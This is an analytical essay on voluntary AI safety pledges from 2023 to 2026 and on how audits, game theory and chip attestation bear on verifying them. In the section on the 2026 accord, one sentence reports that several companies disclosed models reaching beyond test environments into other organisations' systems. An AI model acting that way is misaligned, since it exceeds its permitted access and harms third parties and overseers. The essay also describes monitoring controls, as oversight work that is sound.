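# What happens to voluntary AI safety pledges when verification technology catches up

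## The pledges AI companies have made and what it means to verify one

Voluntary AI safety pledges are public promises that AI companies make about their own conduct when no law requires them to. Since 2023 the largest developers have promised to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, to guard them against theft, to let outside experts examine them and, in extreme cases, to stop developing a model. Most of these promises concern what happens inside a company's offices and data centres, where outsiders could see very little when the companies made them.

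Outsiders may soon be able to see more of what AI companies do. Some chips can issue a signed statement of their hardware and the software they are running (attestation). Auditors can check a company's claims against non-public information. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to learn how it produces its behaviour. How much these methods can confirm depends on what a company promised, and the wording of the pledges varies a great deal.

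### The pledges, 2023 to 2026

The oldest of the major sets dates from 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced that seven companies had agreed to a list of safeguards: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight others followed in September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments, as they stand in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, are to:

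1. attack their own models in search of flaws ("red-teaming"), with staff and with outside experts, looking at misuse, societal risks and national security concerns such as biological and cyber threats;
2. work toward sharing information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
3. protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone who copies them run the model) against hackers and insiders;
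4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. develop watermarks or similar means of telling AI-generated sound and images from the real thing;
6. publish reports on what each major new model can and cannot do, including the safety tests;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI systems that help with problems such as climate change and early cancer detection.

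Anyone checking the commitments needs to know which models they cover. In July, the commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than anything the industry had released. In September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best, as Wang, Huang and colleagues record in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Under the July wording, a company that trailed the leaders could have kept releasing models without the testing promise ever applying.

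The companies intended to keep to the commitments "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Officials called the pledges a "bridge to government action" in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the first announcement that some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but without details of who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

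In November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to Politico reporting cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

At the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. "Frontier" models are those at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. The companies promise to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, as appropriate, during training. They also promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless they can mitigate it, and to explain what they will do when a model reaches one. If they cannot keep the risk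 below the threshold, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", which goes further than anything in the 2023 list.

A company sets out its thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy that specifies which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted frameworks in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024, and the Seoul text drew on them, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation. So when these three signatories promised to have a framework, they already had one. The number of signatories had risen to twenty by November 2025, but eight of them, including all three Chinese companies, had published no framework, by the count in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework without special technology. It is much harder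 to find out whether the company follows its framework, which it can also rewrite.

The US government returned to voluntary pledges in 2026, after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed cases in which their models reached beyond test environments, some of them into other organisations' systems. On 29 September President Donald Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes at length:

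- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, around areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work;
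- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now there is no penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. While praising self-policing, Trump also told reporters that it is "very hard" to have somebody come in and "get into these models" because they are so complex, which is a fair description of the verification problem.

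The September text had no dates, but on 3 December 2026 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It also "will aim to" hold a meeting of the independent board committee by that day to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026). The auditors have no deadline for completing any work. The statement lists SpaceX, whereas the September signature was for xAI.

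The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, which governments signed alongside companies, came after the September accord but before its deadlines. The list of signatories has changed since. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups; the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, now including Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies. Of the six companies in the September accord, only OpenAI and Anthropic appear on either list. Developers who sign commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. They also commit to support independent evaluation "where appropriate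 and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A developer that currently admits no outside evaluators could arguably continue to refuse them and still comply. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak.

### Four kinds of promise

Most of what the companies have promised falls under four headings, and each heading calls for different evidence.

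| Kind | What the company promises | Examples | What a checker would have to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | To limit, report or halt its use of computing power | Not developing a model above a risk threshold (Seoul); shutdown during training (Paris) | What the company's chips were doing, and whether it has other chips |
| Evaluations | To test what a model can do or tends to do, and report the result | Red-teaming before release (White House 2023); risk assessment (Seoul) | Whether the tests took place, and on the model the company released |
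| Access | To let outsiders examine models or practices | Testing before release (Bletchley); the external auditor (2026 accord) | What the outsiders saw, and what the company kept back |
| Data | To protect model weights and users' information | Safeguards against hackers and insiders (White House 2023) | Who can reach the data, and whether other copies exist |

Unlike the pledges' other subjects, compute is only implied. Neither the 2023 commitments nor the Paris Call contains a figure for computing power, but training a frontier model occupies a very large number of chips, so a promise to stop training is in practice a promise about how those chips will be used next.

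A single sentence in a pledge can also belong under two headings. A promise to hire outside experts to attack a model, for example, commits the company to both an evaluation and access. Some of the 2023 commitments, such as watermarking and the pledge to work on society's greatest challenges, fit nowhere in the table.

Access varies most in depth. An accord auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that under a US government framework of August 2026 for reviewing models before release, officials would keep a submitted model in a high-security environment for 30 days and limit the company's own employees' use of it. A company could truthfully call either arrangement "outside scrutiny".

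### What verification means

Verifying a pledge means using evidence the company does not control to establish whether a stated claim is true. This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word, and people in AI policy often confuse verification with three related ideas.

An AI company might promise to test, before release, whether each new model can help with biological weapons. Running the test is evaluation, and publishing the results is transparency. Verification would let someone else establish that the test took place, that the tested model was the one customers later received, and that the published results are the actual ones. Enforcement would be a fine or a lost contract if the company skipped the test. A company can publish a lot about its testing and still give readers no way to check it. Verification can also exist without enforcement, for example if an accord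 auditor reports a broken control to the board committee and nothing happens.

The Paris Call circulates in two versions. The French presidency's text, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification" as urgent aims, and the Dutch government published the same list. The version on the Canadian prime minister's site leaves out verification. Listing verification separately, as the longer version does, implies that the other three aims do not already provide it.

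In an audit, an outside party uses non-public information to check a company's claims and practices. The audit counts as verification only to the extent that the auditor can access evidence the company has not selected.

Pledges also differ in how a claim relates to its proof, and the 2023 commitments supply a case of each sort.

A company can keep a pledge without outsiders being able to confirm it. The White House text calls for a "robust insider threat detection program" to stop employees from stealing model weights. OpenAI's public documents showed no such programme at the end of 2024, though the company may well have had one. Companies have a decent reason not to disclose how they watch for theft, so an outsider reading their websites cannot tell whether a company lacks a programme or is keeping it private.

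A company may not have published the evidence that would prove its claim. Salesforce said it encouraged outsiders to find flaws through its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report them. Wang and colleagues gave it no credit because they could not find a statement that the programme covered Salesforce's AI systems. One line in the programme's rules would have made the coverage clear without weakening security.

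*A claim can be too vague to be true or false.* The companies committed "generally" to "protecting children". Meta works with two child-protection organisations, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. It also encrypts messages end to end, which prevents detection of child sexual exploitation on its platforms. Both facts are public, but they don't establish whether Meta kept the promise. More evidence wouldn't either, because the text doesn't indicate what would count as keeping it.

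Better technology helps most with claims like OpenAI's, where the evidence exists but showing it would reveal too much. Verifying Salesforce's claim requires no new technology. Better technology couldn't help verify the pledge to protect children until somebody rewrote that pledge.

### How the 2023 commitments scored

In August 2025, Wang and colleagues published the most thorough attempt to find out whether companies kept the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, between two and seven for each, using the White House wording and adding criteria for each answer. Applying these to 16 companies produced 480 questions. They gathered material the companies had published up to 31 December 2024, partly by hand and partly with a script that queried an AI search engine, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of the researchers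 independently answered every question, giving a source and a quotation each time. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. That is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of it to the commitments' ambiguous wording.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories scored higher because their business practices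 fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores are weak evidence of how much signing changed companies' behaviour.

Scores also varied widely between commitments. Watermarking scored highest at 92%, but many companies earned those points because they make no audio or image models to mark. Among the eight that do, the average was still 84%. Red-teaming averaged 35% and rewards for outside reporting 34%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

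Model-weight security was the lowest, at 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. (The paper also contains a figure of 22.9%. The gap comes from Palantir, which is among the eleven zeros in the text but has full marks in the detailed table. With Palantir at zero the average works out at 17%. Those three points out of 480 shift the overall mean by less than one percentage point.)

Each of the eleven zeros in this study means that the search found no public document good enough to demonstrate compliance. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, so a company could keep its word on weight security and still score zero. Disclosing its defences in full could even weaken them. The commitment also had little to apply to at companies that mostly do not develop models. Seventeen months after the first signatures, then, a member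 of the public had no way of telling whether those eleven companies protected their weights.

A score of one needs the same caution, though readers of the study may more easily forget this. Every point rests on a company's own published account, and Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when the company's other conduct worked against them, as with Meta and child protection. By the stricter definition above, the study measured transparency and did not verify any pledges. The 53% figure could underestimate how many promises the companies kept, because some do work they don't publish, or overestimate it, because some may overstate what they have done.

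Wang and colleagues draw three recommendations from the exercise:

- **Precision.** A commitment should name a specific goal and the evidence that would be enough to show completion.
- **Targeting.** Governments should write commitments for a particular company or a particular layer of the AI supply chain, instead of asking the same of a chipmaker, a software vendor and a model developer.
- **Public verification.** Companies should report on what they did for each commitment, for instance six months after signing, and make clear what they changed because of it.

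The last of these uses "verification" more loosely than this section does, since readers have to trust what a company reports about itself. But such a report would give an outside checker a specific claim to test, which most of the 2023 commitments do not.

Some of the commitments due in December 2026 are more precise. A company could prove that it met the 31 December deadline to "hire an external auditor" by naming the firm. The promise that a board committee "will aim to" meet is weaker, since a company that tried and failed to convene it would have kept its word. The internal controls are to monitor models around "critical areas", but the signatories had not fully defined those areas when they agreed on the dates, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the meeting. Until they do, an auditor can confirm that a company has controls but not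 that they cover what the company promised.

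## How the chance of being caught changes what companies promise

A company that has promised to test each new model before release can save time and money by skipping a test. Whether skipping is worthwhile depends on how likely outsiders are to find out and what they would do about it. Game theorists call this an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks on someone who may have an interest in breaking an obligation. Work on these games began with arms control in the 1960s and later spread to auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection games*, 2002). The inspector mainly wants to deter violations and, if deterrence fails, to catch them quickly (Avenhaus, *Applications of Inspection Games*, 2004).

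### The inspection game

The simplest version needs three quantities: the gain from breaking the pledge (g), the loss if outsiders find out (L) and the probability that they do (p). A company that breaks its pledge collects g for certain and expects to lose p times L. If it cares only about money, it keeps the pledge when

pL ≥ g.

Suppose that skipping a round of safety tests gets a model to market a few weeks early, which is worth $50 million, and that being caught would cost the company $400 million in lost contracts and customers. Skipping the tests is then profitable only if the chance of being caught is below 12.5% (50/400). At 5%, the expected loss is $20 million and the company skips the tests, while at 20% it is $80 million and the company runs them. Raising the chance from 20% to 90% doesn't change what the company does. The threshold is lower for managers who believe in the pledge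 for its own sake, because breaking the pledge is worth less to them.

Now suppose discovery would cost the company only $10 million. Even if it were certain to be caught, it would still be $40 million better off by skipping the tests. Whenever the loss from being caught (L) is smaller than the gain from skipping the tests (g), better chips, audits or interpretability will not change the company's behaviour, though they will give the public a better record of the breach. The White House accord of September 2026 has no penalty, so for its signatories L depends entirely on how customers, employees, investors and governments respond.

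Scholars of treaties have argued for decades about whether the risk of detection is enough to deter violations. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes held that a high probability of discovery deters "regardless of the prospect of sanctions", because it reduces the benefit a violator can expect. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that transparency matters almost entirely because of the reaction it provokes. They cited Fred Iklé's 1961 article "After Detection—What?" and the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s. American officials knew of or suspected some of Japan's violations of that treaty, but domestic politics kept them from responding effectively.

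Both sides can be right, because whether detection reduces the gain from breaking a pledge depends on where that gain comes from. A company that secretly trains a larger model than it promised gains a lead over rivals who are keeping to the limit. Once those rivals find out, they can stop keeping to it, and the lead shrinks. But a company that skips a test to save money keeps the savings even if others find out.

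An outside inspector also has to decide how much to look at. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which a company has 20 controls and an auditor inspects 8 of them, with an 80% chance of spotting a deficiency in any control inspected. The chance of catching a given deficiency is 8/20 × 0.8, or 32%, in one audit and 1 − 0.68³, or 68.6%, over three annual audits. One audit is therefore enough to deter the company in the $400 million example. If L were $100 million, the tipping point would be 50%, so one audit would not be enough. Three would be, but only if the $50 million is a one-off gain. A company that gains $50 million every year would keep cheating, because its expected loss is only $32 million a year.

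The three-year figure also assumes that the auditor draws a new sample each time. If the auditor inspects the same eight controls every year, the company can neglect the other twelve without being caught. *Data Governance* recommends raising the detection rate within each audit, or choosing the controls better, rather than hiring more auditors. In its example, though, a perfect detection rate would raise the chance of being caught in each audit to only 40%, while inspecting all 20 controls would raise it to 80%. The recommendation makes sense if automated checks are cheap, but cheap checks would probably also let an auditor cover more controls.

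So far the inspector's effort has been fixed. Suppose instead that the inspector also weighs costs and benefits. An inspection costs $2 million, always finds a breach, and is worth $20 million to the inspector when it does. Inspecting then pays only if companies break the pledge more than 10% of the time, and breaking it pays only if inspections happen less than 12.5% of the time. The one stable outcome is for companies to cheat 10% of the time and for the inspector to look 12.5% of the time. If a government doubles L to $800 million, the inspector can halve inspections to 6.25%, and companies still cheat 10% of the time. Game theorists call this the "paradox of penalties". Lowering the cost of an inspection to $500,000 does reduce cheating, to 2.5%.

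That is an argument for better verification technology over bigger penalties, but people do not behave quite as the theory predicts. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reviews laboratory experiments in which harsher punishments did lead to fewer inspections, but offenders also responded to the punishments more than predicted. The paradox also arises only if the inspector is free to inspect less. An auditor with a fixed annual programme cannot do that, nor can a monitoring system that records every training run.

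### False alarms

Real checks miss some cheats and flag some honest companies. Suppose that 200 companies make the same pledge and 10% of them cheat. A check that flags 90% of the cheats and 5% of the honest companies would flag 18 of the 20 cheats and 9 of the 180 honest companies. A newspaper that reported all 27 flags as broken promises would be wrong a third of the time. The check is much better at clearing companies, since only two of the 173 it does not flag are cheating.

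Flags become less reliable as cheating becomes rarer. If only 2% of companies cheat, a flag from the same check is right about 27% of the time. The check's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to below 1% for flags to be right two times in three again. A programme that deters most cheating will therefore produce mostly false accusations unless the check improves too. Adding a second check can help. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, a company that fails both is cheating about 87% of the time, even when only 2% of companies cheat. Two checks that both rely on logs the company supplied are not independent. Only six companies signed the 2026 accord, so these percentages are best read as averages over many checks.

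False alarms also change the company's calculation. If honest companies lose L as well when a check flags them wrongly, and f is the rate at which that happens, the condition becomes

(p − f)L ≥ g.

A company can still come out ahead by cheating when a check catches 15% of cheats, even though that is above the 12.5% tipping point. If the check also wrongly flags 5% of honest companies, cheating raises the chance of a penalty by only 10 percentage points. That adds $40 million to the expected penalty, less than the company gains by cheating. An honest company, meanwhile, expects to lose 5% of $400 million, or $20 million, each time it is checked. A follow-up investigation that clears the company would reduce this loss. Otherwise, the company can avoid the loss by not making the pledge.

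### When silence becomes informative

Better verification also makes it easier for companies to prove things about themselves, which affects what outsiders should infer when a company proves nothing. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) illustrates this with a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can stay silent about the number but cannot lie. If the label reads "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. If there is no label, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is bad, so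 the salesman does best to disclose everything.

In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith works through an example in which student grades are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, an employer assumes the rest average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by revealing their grade. Once they do, the average of those still silent drops to 2.45, so students above 2.45 reveal theirs too. This continues until only the worst student, who gains nothing by revealing a grade, is left.

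By this argument, if a company could easily prove that it tested a model for dangerous biological knowledge but offers no proof, it probably did not run the test or did not like the result. But the argument only works under conditions that AI companies often do not meet.

Proof has to be cheap. In a model that Verrecchia published in 1983, and that Smith also sets out, disclosure costs an amount c, and the company discloses only results above a threshold T that satisfies

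T − c = the average of all results below T.

For safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, the threshold T is twice the disclosure cost c. If disclosure costs the equivalent of 10 points, companies hide every score below 20, and at a cost of 50 nobody discloses anything. The cost may be the expense of producing the proof or the harm done by revealing it. In *Proprietary and nonproprietary disclosures*, Dye defines information as proprietary when its release reduces the value of the company's future cash flows. Details of how a company guards its model weights are a clear example, and arms treaty negotiators have faced the same conflict between openness and security. Technology that proves a claim without exposing the underlying information lowers c, which narrows the range of results companies can reasonably withhold.

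Outsiders also have to know that the company has a result. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) is the classic treatment of why managers withhold information even when it is no trade secret. In one of the models that came out of it, there is a probability p′ that the company has no result to show and no way of proving that it has none. Companies with bad results can then hide among those with none. As Jiang sets it out in *Communication games between managers and market* (2025), the company withholds every result below a cut-off y, where

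p′(μ − y) = (1 − p′) × (the area under F from the lowest possible result up to y).

Here μ is the average result and F(x) is the share of results at or below x. If results are spread evenly from 0 to 100, companies hide those below 41 when there is a 50% chance that a company has no result to report. The cut-off drops to 24 when that chance is 10%, and to 9 when it is 1%. At 10%, about a third of companies say nothing, and two-thirds of those are hiding a result below 24.

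Outsiders have a reason to verify that a company tests its models even if the company has not promised to publish the results. If they can confirm that it tests every model, a lack of results can no longer explain its silence, so it faces pressure to publish.

Milgrom acknowledged that his argument also assumes the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." If the buyer can't, a company can run forty evaluations and publish only its ten best. He showed that when the buyer can take in only a fixed number of results, the seller reports the most favourable ones. A careful reader then assumes that none of the thirty unpublished results is better than the worst of the ten published.

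The claim also has to be specific enough to check. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. No one can verify this because "best" has no definite meaning. The 2023 commitment to "protecting children" is also too vague to check, so readers can't infer anything from a company's silence about it.

Under these conditions, it would have been unfair to assume the worst about the eleven companies that scored zero on weight security in the study by Wang and colleagues. The theory also predicts behaviour imperfectly. Smith notes that managers in ordinary businesses disclose bad news more often than these models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits.

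### The work nobody measures

Suppose outsiders can now check one part of a pledge accurately but can't check another part at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), studied this problem using the example of teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. These teachers have a reason to teach what is on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Some even cheat. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving students the answers to a statewide test.

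In their starkest result, a homeowner hires a building contractor and can measure whether he finishes on time, but not whether he is careful or gives good advice. Without some care, the job is worthless. For a fixed fee, the contractor is willing to work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how he divides them. If the homeowner adds a bonus for punctuality, the contractor earns more from an hour spent on speed than from an hour spent on care, so he spends all his hours on speed. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though punctuality is valuable and easy to measure.

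In less extreme cases some reward is worth having. When the measured task can be measured exactly, and the worker does some of the other task anyway, the best reward is

B₁ − kB₂,

where B₁ is the value of a little more measured work, B₂ the value of a little more unmeasured work, and k the amount of unmeasured work the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured work. If B₁ is $1 and B₂ is $2, the best reward is 40 cents when k is 0.3 and nothing when k is 0.5. When k is negative, because doing one task makes the other easier, the reward should be more than the full dollar.

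Much depends on whether verified safety work crowds out the rest or supports it. A company that gets public credit for the hours outside experts spend attacking its model may pay for many hours of routine attacks and think less about unfamiliar risks. Detailed test records, by contrast, help auditors and also help the company's own engineers find faults. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. An AI company could give them to separate teams. This protects the unmeasured work only if its team has a budget that management can't divert when the measured results look poor.

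### Kept promises that asked for little

Downs and colleagues argued that a high rate of kept promises may only show how little the parties promised. They were responding to scholars who had found that states mostly comply with treaties with hardly any enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters little.

The comparison is with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen of the district's concerts and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and finds about the same number. But orchestras with less rehearsal time choose easier music, so she would have to account for the difficulty of the pieces to learn anything from the mistakes.

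Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's difficulty by its "depth", or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of a trade agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each is tempted to cheat by keeping its own tariffs high. To sustain a 5% cut, the countries need to be ready to suspend cooperation for two periods after a violation. No punishment, even a permanent end to cooperation, can sustain a cut deeper than 37.19%. The exact figures depend on the utility functions and the 5% interest rate they chose, but the general pattern does not. As agreements get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits, so more enforcement is needed.

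They found much of the record consistent with this. The SALT II arms agreement of 1979, for example, allowed a 50–70% increase in nuclear weapons. But they acknowledged that later agreements made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement. The Soviet Union was collapsing at the time, so it is hard to tell what the two sides would have done without those agreements. The argument shows that compliance figures can mislead, but it doesn't prove that enforcement is necessary.

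The warning applies to AI pledges. The Seoul promise to have a safety framework required almost no change from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which already had one. To judge what a kept pledge achieved, one needs to know what the company was doing before it signed and what it would probably have done without the pledge.

In the inspection game, a deeper pledge has a higher g, because a company gains more by breaking a pledge that demands more. If the loss from being caught, L, is $400 million and the chance of detection is 2%, a company has a financial reason to keep only pledges that cost it up to $8 million. At a 20% chance, the limit is $80 million. Better detection therefore lets companies make larger promises that outsiders have reason to believe. It can also lead companies to promise less on paper, because a company that expects nobody to check can promise almost anything.

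### Four outcomes for a pledge that becomes testable

When a pledge becomes testable, a company can keep it and show that it does, narrow it, or drop it. Legislators can also turn it into law. To cover all of these outcomes, the inspection game must also include W, the cost of openly withdrawing the pledge. Keeping the pledge costs the company g, the gain it gives up. Breaking it secretly costs an expected pL, the chance of being caught times the loss if caught. A company that cares only about money picks the option with the lowest of these three costs.

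In the $50 million pledge example, if L is $400 million and the chance of detection is 5%, secretly breaking the pledge has an expected cost of $20 million. That makes it the cheapest option unless withdrawing costs even less. At a 90% chance of detection, the expected cost rises to $360 million, so the company no longer considers it. Whether the company then keeps the pledge depends on W, the cost of withdrawing. It keeps the pledge if withdrawing would cost $100 million in lost trust, but withdraws if the cost would be $30 million. In the second case, better detection ends secret cheating without producing any more safety testing.

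A company may keep its pledge and let outsiders confirm it. By the disclosure argument, this should spread quickly once claims are easy to prove, because each company that proves its claim makes those that stay silent look worse. Downs and colleagues' argument implies that the shallowest pledges will be the first to be kept and verified. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument implies that companies will best keep the part of a pledge that is measured, so observers should also look for cuts to the unmeasured part.

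A company can **narrow** the pledge by rewriting it to cover fewer models, start at a higher threshold or apply only "where appropriate". If detection rises to 10%, the company in the example has reason to keep pledges that cost up to $40 million, so cutting the cost of this one by a fifth would give it reason to keep it. A company can also narrow a pledge without changing the wording, by moving its effort to whatever the auditor counts. A shorter pledge isn't always weaker. Replacing "protecting children" with two specific duties would reduce the scope on paper but give a checker something to test. Comparing what the company has to do under each version shows whether the pledge has become weaker.

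The company may **drop the pledge**, either by withdrawing it or by letting it lapse. This is the likely outcome when g is large and W is small, or when false alarms make participation burdensome even for honest companies. Withdrawal is public, so by Grossman's reasoning outsiders should assume the worst about a company that withdraws just as a check becomes available. If several rivals withdraw together and give the same innocent reason, outsiders learn less about each of them, and W falls for all.

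When a legislature or regulator turns a pledge into a legal duty, it can attach penalties to L, and companies can no longer simply withdraw. Companies that already keep a burdensome pledge have a reason to want this, since the law also binds competitors who don't. *Data Governance* describes a related case as a coordination game between firms with one good and one bad stable outcome, where a statute removes the bad one. If each company would keep a pledge as long as the others did, a law could assure each of them that the others will.

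Trade is the closest precedent in Downs and colleagues' evidence. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed on much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where rulings take effect unless every member rejects them. Downs and colleagues believe the deeper cuts would have been impossible without stronger enforcement. However, governments negotiated the two together, so the timing does not show whether enforcement made the deeper cuts possible or whether governments that already wanted those cuts were more willing to accept stronger enforcement.

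## Compute pledges: counting chips, hours and training runs

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The company promised to devote 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to this work over four years. Ten months later the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Soon afterwards Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about six people familiar with the team, that it never got close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites Kahn's report as evidence that leading companies have sometimes fallen short of commitments to invest in safety.

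An outsider with complete records of OpenAI's chips would still have had trouble proving that the company broke its word. "Secured" could mean only chips already running or also chips on order. "To date" fixes the amount as of July 2023, so if the company's capacity grew tenfold over the four years, the promised 20% would be only 2% of what it had at the end. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. Under the last schedule, OpenAI had not yet broken the pledge when it disbanded the team.

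OpenAI also did not promise to publish how much compute it counted towards the 20%, or define what would qualify. Training a chatbot to follow instructions draws on alignment research and also makes a better product. Under a loose definition, OpenAI could have counted a lot of ordinary product work towards the 20% without giving the team any more chips.

A newer figure shows how easy it is to lose track of what a percentage is measured against. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* put the compute used for the company's new safety monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (inference means running a model, as opposed to training it). This is clearer than the 2023 statement, but it gives no total. If the monitored work uses a tenth of the company's compute, monitoring uses 2% of the company's compute.

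### Building the account

A company can promise to spend a share of its compute on safety, to keep training runs below a ceiling, or to pause. To check any of these pledges, outsiders need to know what the company's chips were doing. The best-known compute thresholds come from governments. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations). A 2023 US executive order also tied reporting duties to compute, until another order revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on companies' self-reported figures. None had an independent technical way to confirm that a figure was accurate or that a company had disclosed all its runs.

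Baker and colleagues say a checker has to establish both that chips are being used as declared and that there are no undeclared uses. Their report is about treaties between states, but most of the procedure also applies to companies.

Checking a compute pledge starts with a declaration in which the company lists its chips and their locations, and logs which jobs ran on them and for how long. The checker compares the list with records that the company does not control, such as the chipmaker's sales or the bills of cloud providers that rent chips out. These providers already record chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw for commercial reasons. Ansari notes that the providers' records leave out chips that a company runs on its own premises, and that nobody totals them across providers.

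Next, the chips provide evidence for the log through attestation. Each chip with this feature contains a private key that is meant to be impossible to extract. When the machine starts up, the hardware computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the software it loads. The checker sends a random number, and the chip replies with a signed message containing that number and the hash. The signature shows that a genuine chip replied, and the random number shows that the reply is new. If the hash matches that of a program the checker has already examined, the checker knows which program the chip loaded. Nvidia has sold AI chips that can do this since the H100, mainly so that customers can process private data on rented machines.

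The signed record has to cover the settings, the data and the model as well as the program, since the same training code can produce a small model or a very large one. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems, because even when the system software is known to be sound, a checker still needs a reliable way to identify the code, model and data of a job that somebody has tried to disguise.

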